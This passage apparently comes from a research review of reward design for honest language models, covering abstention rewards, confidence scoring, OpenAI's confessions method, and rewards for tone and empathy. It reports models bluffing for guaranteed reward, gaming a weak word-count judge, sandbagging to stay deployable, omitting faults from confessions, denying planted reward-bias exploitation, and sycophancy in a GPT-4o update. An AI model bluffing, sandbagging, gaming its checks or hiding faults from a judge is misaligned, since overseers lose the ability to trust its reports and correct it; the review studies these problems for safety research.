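In the last case, the model often said "I don't know" when it knew the answer. Ideally, a model would decide question by question whether to answer, but training here mostly changed its general willingness to answer. *UCPO* (2026) tries to avoid such imbalances by adjusting the reward for uncertainty during training, based on the model's progress and the question's difficulty.

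### When the bluff is the safe choice

An abstention reward gives a model a fixed reward for saying it doesn't know, and the checker doesn't test whether that is true. Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's study concerns a less benign case, in which a dishonest claim earns the guaranteed reward.

Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can run the program on that input. If it answers "correct", no finite set of tests can confirm the answer. With a reward based on tests, the model therefore earns a reward for answering "correct" on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. To study such cases, the researchers rewarded the answer "correct" without running any tests.

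On a buggy program, the model can bluff by calling it correct, which always earns b. Or it can attempt to prove the bug, which earns r if the checker accepts the failing input and nothing otherwise. If attempts succeed with probability p, they earn pr on average. In a GRPO group of n replies with k bluffs, the expected advantages are

bluff: (b − pr) × (n − k) / n

attempt: (pr − b) × k / n

so training favors honest attempts when

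pr / b > 1

If the model's attempts succeed with probability p = 0.66 and the reward for a successful attempt is r/b = 1.4 times the reward for a bluff, the average reward for an attempt is 0.66 × 1.4 = 0.92 times the bluff's, so training favors bluffing. To change that, r/b would have to be at least 1.52. If the success rate rises to 0.77 and the rewards stay the same, an attempt's average reward is 1.08 times the bluff's, and training favors honesty.

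This is the abstention rule in another form. Adding λ to each of the rule's three payoffs changes no advantages and gives 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The condition pr/b > 1 then becomes p > λ/(1 + λ).

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on two code models, the GSM8K model above, and logic problems in Datalog, a simple logic language. In the logic problems, the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It earned b for saying that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. To earn r, it had to say that the statement does not follow and list every statement that does, so that a program could check the list.

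The researchers measured honesty as the share of test cases on which the model gave the true verdict when the false one had the guaranteed reward. They counted a run as surviving if honesty ended at 60% or more and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some that started slightly below 1 also survived.

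### The checker and the lottery

Those survivors suggest that the starting ratio isn't the whole explanation. A checker rewards only valid attempts, so training also improves the attempts. If the success rate rises fast enough, pr/b can pass 1 before bluffing replaces them, which is the race in the study's title.

To isolate the effect, the researchers ran a control they call the lottery, which gave honest verdicts a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The lottery and the checker therefore gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement.

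On one set of logic problems with a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. The checked runs' success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put the ratio at about 1.07. Across nine matched pairs that started below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two ended between survival and collapse, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. This is good evidence that checking matters beyond the average reward it gives, at least near the threshold. Far below the threshold, the checked runs collapsed too.

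After collapse, the model's activations still distinguished true claims from false ones. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to these activations. In ten collapsed logic models, it still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly in 92 to 99% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The researchers call the behavior bluffing because the models gave the false answer even though their activations still contained the information needed for the true one.

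### An early dip and a ceiling

Training also includes programs that really are correct. On these, "correct" is the right verdict, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs too. Honesty therefore rises at a given step only if

pr / b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this extra pull and p now gives more weight to the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. As the model settles on the right verdict for the correct programs, they stop affecting training and κ shrinks. A run that starts just above the basic threshold can therefore become less honest before it recovers.

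The table covers the two code models after 100 steps, or 200 for Phi-3.5 at a ratio of 1.25. Each cell gives the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, then the share of correct programs that it called correct.

| Starting pr/b | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 66% / 80% | 65% / 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% / 100% | 3% / 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
| 2 | 74% / 79% | 66% / 78% |
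| 3 | 93% / 45% | 87% / 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model had stopped identifying any buggy programs by step 30, and its detection rate was still recovering at step 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, the detection rate didn't drop. The model identified 92% of the buggy programs by step 10, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a similar effect, because the push toward "buggy" spreads to programs that work. Based on gradient measurements before training, the highest ratio that avoids this is about 2.2. At a ratio of 3, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. These runs would have looked best to a developer who measured only how many bugs the model reported.

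Even at a ratio of 2, the average of the two percentages rose by only about three points for each model. The reward mostly kept honesty from collapsing and did little to improve judgment. The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker on code than on logic, because each code run used a single random seed and none used a ratio between 0.95 and 1.25.

### Generous, then cut

These results suggest starting with a large reward for checked attempts, so that the success rate rises and the early incentive to bluff fades. The developer cuts the reward to the intended payoff once the success rate is high enough to make pr/b greater than 1 at that payoff.

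The researchers tried this in the case worked above, with p = 0.66 and r/b close to 1.4. When they trained the model at that payoff from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and was between 20% and 47% after 160 steps. In a second version, they first rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, which raised p to 0.77. When they then trained at the same payoff, honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. They ran each version with three seeds, but all three runs of the second version started from the same improved model.

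On easier logic problems, the schedule worked even when the generous phase used the lottery, but honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. With the checker, honesty stayed between 89% and 99%.

These logic problems have a simpler solution. Both verdicts can come with evidence, so a developer can give no reward for unsupported claims. Runs that did this stayed 90 to 99.5% honest. The schedule is useful for tasks like code review, where one verdict has no such evidence, but the researchers didn't test it on those tasks. Their models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they used the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would lower the threshold on one logic model from r/b = 1.3 to about 1.

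### Rewarding stated confidence

A choice between answering and abstaining discards information, because a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure give the same reply. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.

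Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.27. If the chance is p, stating it honestly earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The second property depends on the scoring rule. A logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier score here, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, even when the model reports its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. By this calculation, answering wrong on purpose would score higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

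Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several passages, and removed some of the relevant passages to create uncertainty. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
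|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration matters to users because, as MIT EECS (2026) points out in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a model that reports 95% confidence when it is right half the time gives them no reason to seek a second opinion. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than extra reasoning, since asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

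A model can have low calibration error without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have no calibration error. In comparisons of a right answer with a wrong one, the trained model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. On unfamiliar datasets, it also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

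In principle, training a model to state its confidence removes the need to choose λ beforehand, because each user can apply a threshold afterward. A hospital could ignore answers below 90% confidence, and a trivia app could show everything. But when Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on mathematics, models trained with a particular λ scored higher than a confidence-trained model with a threshold whenever errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high.

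### Honesty with an answer key

All these methods need a way to check answers during training. TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation compare replies with reference answers, and computing the Brier score requires knowing whether the answer was right. Bottman and Oblomkov need to check only one of the two verdicts, but without that check their reward becomes the lottery.

A model can carry the habit over to questions that have no answer key, and some signs suggest it would. TruthRL reduced false answers on datasets it had not trained on, and the Brier reward halved calibration error on them. But these datasets also had answer keys, which the researchers needed to measure the improvement. These experiments can't show whether a model's stated 70% confidence means anything when it judges a business plan or explains its own conduct.

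Even with an answer key, the rewards check only whether an answer is right, not whether "I don't know" is true. Wei and colleagues tried to check this by sampling 256 answers to each question before training and marking the question as unknown if all of them were wrong. They then gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on those questions. This worked slightly worse than the plain reward, probably because the model kept learning while the list of unknown questions stayed the same.

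## Can a model be rewarded for honest reports about its own conduct?

A reward for abstaining depends on an answer key, but a model's account of its own conduct seldom has one. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method, called confessions, that rewards such accounts anyway. After the model answers, it writes a separate report on how well the answer followed its instructions, and a judge rewards the report only for honesty. With this training, a version of GPT-5 Thinking admitted most of its misconduct in tests, and OpenAI attributes nearly all the unreported cases to confusion rather than concealment. The evidence is much weaker for faults that a judge can't verify, and the method doesn't aim to improve the answers.

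### Two outputs with separate rewards

In the procedure that OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes, the model first answers the user as usual and is rewarded for qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A system message from the developer then prompts the model for a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

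The judge scores the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of the uncertainties. It has no label showing whether the answer broke a rule. As OpenAI notes, a developer with such labels could penalize the violation directly and wouldn't need a confession. Because the judge works without labels, a developer can add confessions to any training task.

The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. Suppose a coding model cheats on its tests and earns 1 for the answer, plus another 1 if a judge accepts its confession. If admitting the cheating cancelled the first reward, an honest confession would earn 1 in total and a denial that fooled the judge would earn 2. With separate rewards, the honest confession also earns 2, so a denial gains nothing and loses a point if the judge detects it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About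 Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they took.

Kim and Kumar needed a similar split in their refusal training because, without it, the effects of rewarding harmful reasoning spread to the answers. OpenAI also used different examples for the two kinds of training. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, the model spent 25% of its training on confessions and the rest on ordinary tasks.

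### How often GPT-5 Thinking confessed

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports on 12 tests designed to provoke misconduct in a model. One required a program that ran in essentially zero seconds, which is impossible. In 11 of the tests, the model confessed at least half the times it misbehaved.

OpenAI reports that, averaged over its tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. This headline figure is a share of all replies, including those that followed instructions. It would mean that the model failed to admit about one violation in nine if it misbehaved in 40% of its replies, but nearly three-quarters of its violations if it misbehaved in only 6%.

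The summary gives a full breakdown for the five tests of hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model admitted roughly 84 to 94% of its hallucinations, depending on how the missing 4.7% of replies are classified. It also confessed to hallucinating in about a fifth of the replies that had no hallucination. A user who relied on the confessions would have caught most false answers but distrusted many sound ones.

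### What the training changed

GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well even before this training. To see what the training changed, Barak and colleagues had a second judge sort confessions from a newer training run by whether they named the misconduct as the reason an instruction was broken, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out, or denied it. Training mainly replaced uncertainty with a clear admission of failure when the model had misbehaved, and changed little when it had behaved well.

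More definite confessions are useful, but they aren't necessarily more honest. The researchers found no deliberate omissions in the model's confessions even before training, so there was little concealment for training to remove. The tests put pressure on the model to misbehave in its answer, not to lie about it afterward. Training may have made the model more thorough in reviewing its work.

Results appeared to get worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the threshold. Discussing these results, Barak, Wu and colleagues agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. Establishing the reason usually takes an experiment,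 such as running the same prompt without the threat. The researchers said they would study the problem further before deploying confessions.

### Is confessing easier than fooling the judge?

Barak and colleagues argue that even if a model can learn to fool the judge of its answers, it usually won't learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. They imagine a programming problem on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so, and the judge has to check only that one claim instead of searching the whole program for faults.

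Let v be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and d the probability that it accepts a false denial. If each accepted report earns the same reward, honesty pays when

v > d

The judge can therefore be quite inaccurate. Even if it accepts half of all false denials, the model gets more reward on average for confessing honestly, as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions.

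OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The tasks set an exact word count for each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted words badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of the failed answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

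This is good evidence that a hackable judge doesn't always produce dishonest confessions. Barak and colleagues report that confessions were highly accurate for successful answers too, so the model wasn't admitting its failures simply by confessing every time. However, OpenAI did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. The task also suits the argument unusually well, because the evidence is in the text and anyone can count the words in a sentence once the confession identifies it.

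A critic who replied to Barak and colleagues described a harder case. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge won't understand and will mark the confession as inaccurate. A full confession then passes with probability v = 0.95, and one that omits the tampering passes with probability d = 0.999, so the model gets more reward on average by admitting only a few minor faults.

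The researchers replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the policy, along with heavy penalties for omissions. In the critic's example, a penalty would have to be very heavy. If an accepted confession earns 1, a rejected one earns 0 and a detected omission earns −k, honesty pays when

0.95 > 0.999 − 0.001k

which requires k to be greater than 49. The critic instead suggested a bonus for the worst fault that a confession accurately describes. Here a bonus of about 0.05 would be enough, although it would have to be about 4 if the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time. A large bonus would also reward the policy for inventing serious faults that the judge believed.

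Another objection in the same discussion is that a model might learn to report what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Such reports would earn as much reward as honest ones whenever the judge sees only that evidence, and they would omit the faults that people can't detect. Barak and colleagues reply that a model can't perfectly predict what it will get away with, so confessing is safer. A reader proposed planting opportunities to cheat, so that the developer knows in advance what an honest confession should contain. That would supply some ground truth, but the habit of confessing would still have to carry over to cheating that the developer didn't set up.

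### Stock denials and stock admissions

A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't recognized. It can also leave out a problem that it would report if asked directly. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, found such omissions in gpt-5.6-sol, a model with no confession training. The model read 100 logs of an AI agent's work. In each, the agent sent a broad database query that never returned, and the user then asked a question that only this query could answer. The model had to answer the question and fill in a form with a section for unresolved issues.

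The form mentioned the missing result in 29 of the 100 cases and stated that nothing was unresolved in the other 71. A second run gave 30 and 70. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had left data missing, it answered yes for every log. In the second run, 70 answers ignored the missing result and none of their forms mentioned it, so the form added no disclosure beyond what was already in the answers.

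These results show how easily "nothing is unresolved" can become a stock reply. They don't show that OpenAI's method fails, since Rocchia tested one untrained model on one kind of problem and had it write the form together with the answer. A judge that saw only the answer and the form would have little reason to reject the stock reply. A simple program could do better than the judge here by checking the log, because a query with no result contradicts the claim.

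The opposite template is a vague admission, such as "I may not have met every requirement". This is almost always true, and a lenient judge might give it credit for covering uncertainties. The false confessions in the hallucination tests could be an early sign of this habit, or they could be honest caution. OpenAI describes most errors in the confessions as honest confusion. To detect stock admissions, a developer needs to measure how often the model confesses after good answers and after bad ones.

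### Confessions or the model's own reasoning?

Developers can also look for misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reasoning can reveal problems that the developer didn't think to ask about. A confession may miss them, because the model can answer the developer's questions honestly without mentioning anything else. However, OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning.

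In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the chain of thought, the confession, or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved its performance. The poor results are partly due to the tests, many of which measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. Such influence isn't necessarily misconduct, so it might not belong in a confession. The researchers expect a comparison on reward hacking to be more informative but have not yet published one.

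Barak and colleagues also withheld the chain of thought from the judge that scored confessions. They explain that including it didn't seem to help much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if future models' reasoning became unreadable.

### Does honest reporting carry over?

A model that confesses in training may still conceal its conduct elsewhere. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) had some success in getting honesty to carry over, using imitation instead of a reward. It trained models on conversations in which an assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits it. When later questioned about hidden objectives, the models revealed them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. Without the training, the model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

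But half of those training conversations contain a false answer, and the model learned to give false answers too. In spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li reproduced the method with GPT-4.1 and tested the trained model on factual questions that the original model could answer. It got 48% wrong. Training on mistakes the model had made by itself reduced the error rate to 11%, but the honesty carried over much less well.

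The difference between training on supplied mistakes and training on the model's own was clearest when the model tutored a user while pursuing a hidden objective and then had to answer questions about it. The gap was smaller when a prompt told the model to defend a given answer and conceal any mistake. In that test, the researchers measured how much more often the model confessed when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 48 percentage points after training on supplied mistakes and 5 after training on the model's own, which was no better than with no training. The researchers used one model and mostly one random seed, and couldn't explain the gap. OpenAI's method also trains on a model's own conduct, though it uses a reward rather than imitation, so its confessions need a similar test under pressure to conceal.

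Training a model to confess could also change its answers, because the rewards for answering and confessing, though separate, adjust the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small add-on that is switched off while the model answers and switched on to review the answer. The add-on can use the model's activations but can't affect the answer.

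Dietz and colleagues tested the add-on on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented reward biases and deny doing so. Without the add-on, the model never admitted to exploiting them. With it, the reviews caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers caught only 46.1%, so the add-on probably drew on information that isn't visible in the text. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried two to four review prompts for each version and reported the best. They trained the add-on on written reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward for honesty would work as well.

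### Better reports, not better conduct

Confession training does not change the incentives for the answer. In the word-count experiment, the model kept exploiting the judge even as it learned to admit doing so. If a developer used the confessions to find and penalize misconduct, admitting a fault would again lower the model's reward. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that this kind of training favors both honest models that behave well and dishonest models that hide bad behavior.

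A reader of the follow-up by Barak and colleagues suggested treating confessions as bug reports about the training tasks. If many confessions describe the same way of cheating on a test, the developer can fix the test so that this kind of cheating no longer earns a reward, without penalizing the model for any individual confession.

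## What happens when tone is rewarded?

Unlike a model's report about its own conduct, which a log can sometimes confirm, the tone of a reply can't be checked against a log or answer key. Developers have rewarded tone anyway. OpenAI's reward for a playful personality gave ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins. A reward based on users' reactions helped make an earlier version so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers have also trained models to comfort people, and both judges and human raters saw improvement. Researchers disagree about whether a warmer model makes more factual mistakes.

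### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The model used the words in metaphors, and this did not look especially alarming at the time.

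Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the replies with those words. If these words had not affected the reward, the figure would have been about half.

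Each of these replies may have deserved its reward, but the repetition is a problem. A creature metaphor is playful, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs, and notes that identifying one takes repeated observations. A checker that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that the same joke appears across many replies.

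### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. To use invented numbers, mentions might have tripled from 30 to 90 per 1,000 replies with the instructions and from 1 to 3 per 1,000 without them. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so training on one can change the other.

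OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful replies that earned a high reward contained creature words, so the model began to use those words more often. Developers then used some of the model's replies as examples for imitation training, which made the model more likely to use the words again. A search of the imitation data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

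In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Like other phrase matchers, a word filter can't separate legitimate uses of a word from unwanted ones. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a filter that included the word would have deleted those too.

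OpenAI does not say how it computed the Nerdy reward. It may have used a judge to compare replies with a description of the personality, or a learned preference model to score them. If it used a judge, the case resembles the experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, in which a policy had learned a planted bias toward polite phrases by step 68. OpenAI also doesn't say how much mentioning a goblin raised the reward, and it reports no training run without the reward. Its explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but it rests on correlations and can't show whether a written rule for tone is riskier than a learned preference model.

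### The update that flattered everyone

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious failure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, meant to improve the default personality. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and started to restore the old version the next day.

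The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new reward probably encouraged sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the total reward is

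R = m + w × f

where m is the main reward, f is the reward from user feedback, and w is its weight. With invented scores, an honest reply earns m = 0.8 and f = 0.5, and a flattering one earns m = 0.6 and f = 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total as long as w is below 0.5. Above that, training favors flattery, although neither reward has changed.

This is only partly a case of a rule-checked reward. Thumbs-up ratings are people's own reactions, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned them into a reward or what the main reward consisted of. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply right away, but may learn only weeks later that its advice was bad.

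The tests before release also missed the sycophancy. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured it. A small user trial also went well, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now part of the reward. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call". It has since said it will block a release over behavior problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

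### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Researchers have tried to build a reward for empathy that doesn't depend on users' ratings. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had a language model play the user. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the policy, the simulator reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is

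r = e / 100

where e is the final emotion score.

The researchers call this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through stated reasoning steps. This is a weaker sense of the word than in mathematics, because the steps can be consistent without showing that a real person would feel better. The researchers offer only indirect evidence that a person would, reporting that the score correlates strongly with an established questionnaire about helping relationships.

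The best trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 79.2 on a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user, up from 13.3 before training and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%. Math and instruction-following scores each fell by less than two points. However, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from adapting to DeepSeek-V3.

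The policy learned to praise the user and show deeper empathy far more often, but still rarely gave advice. Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that this was real skill rather than padding, because the gains did not track reply length. They also found that praise and empathy lowered the emotion score at first but raised it later in training. This second argument is circular because the emotion score was the reward, so a policy that had learned to flatter the simulator would show the same pattern.

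A stricter simulated user made training worse. It accepted 33% of the policy's approaches, compared with 52% for the ordinary user, and revealed less about its feelings. On a test with the stricter user, the best policy trained with that user scored 44.7, while the best policy trained with the ordinary user scored 59.6. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from.

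### Splitting empathy into three scores

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, use judges to score each reply instead of simulating a whole conversation. The policy first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a response. One score rates whether the analysis understands the user's feelings and needs, one rates how well the response expresses that understanding, and one rates how the user would probably receive it. After rescaling the scores to a range of 0 to 1, the researchers combine them with a harmonic mean:

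E = 3 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/s₃)

A single low score lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. A response with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a harmonic mean of 0.42, while one with 0.6 on all three gets 0.6. An ordinary average would rank the first response higher, at 0.67. The harmonic mean therefore avoids one fault of the weighted sums in medical rubrics, which is that high scores can make up for a very low one.

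A fourth score rates clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery from a bystander's viewpoint. The penalty is half the gap between this score and a perfect 1, so a response that scores 0.7 loses 0.15. When the researchers removed this penalty, the model's warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5. Without the penalty, the policy apparently optimized more for sounding caring.

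The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100 on EQ-Bench3, a judge-scored test of emotional intelligence. The released RLVER model, which was trained from the same model, scored 61.8. That is a gain of 1.7 points, compared with an almost sixfold improvement on RLVER's own benchmark, though RLVER was trained for long conversations rather than for this test.

In a blind study, 68 participants also preferred PERM's replies to the original model's in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday conversations, give or take about 10 points. On empathy alone, they had no preference in those conversations between PERM and a model trained with a general-purpose reward model, but they preferred PERM in harder scenarios.

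Some of the same researchers later tested PERM with a judge not used in training (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*). PERM gained 0.51 points on a five-point scale with the training judge and 0.25 with the outside judge. For users with unfamiliar personality types, however, it gained 0.40 with both, so the first gap doesn't prove that the policy had learned to suit its training judge. A new version of the reward, which writes separate criteria for each user based on past conversations, gained about 0.65 with either judge on the first group of users, but it needs a detailed record of each user.

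### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

The case against warmth began with *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

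The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals in every setting:

| Content of the user's message | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check that training in general wasn't the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and the setting, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Reply length explained little of the difference between the warm and original models. They acknowledge that warm and cold replies may differ in other ways, and they don't claim that every method of making a model warm has this effect. They trained the models by imitation,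 so the study is only indirect evidence about rewards.

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that a fair comparison needs a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three 8-billion-parameter models on the original and the warm versions. In each cell, the first number is the percentage-point change in score after training on the original replies, and the second is the change after training on the warm ones.

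| Test | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. The exception was general knowledge, where Llama and Qwen each lost four more points after training on the warm replies than on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

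The two controls seem to contradict each other, but they used different models. The cold control used two larger open models and GPT-4o, while the neutral control used only small models and nearly ten times as many conversations. The neutral replies were ChatGPT's own, whereas a second model had rewritten the warm ones and may have improved them. Shi and colleagues also measured sycophancy with questions of opinion, so they did not repeat the test in which a user states a false belief. Testing neutral, warm and cold versions of the same replies on the same models could resolve much of the apparent contradiction.

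Another experiment by Shi and colleagues is less favorable to warmth than their title suggests. They trained the models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Most scores held up much better with this data. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The varied tone did better for each model, with changes of −8, +20 and −6. These results support Ibrahim and colleagues' view that warmth has a downside, and Shi and colleagues' view that developers can reduce it by choosing when a model should be warm.

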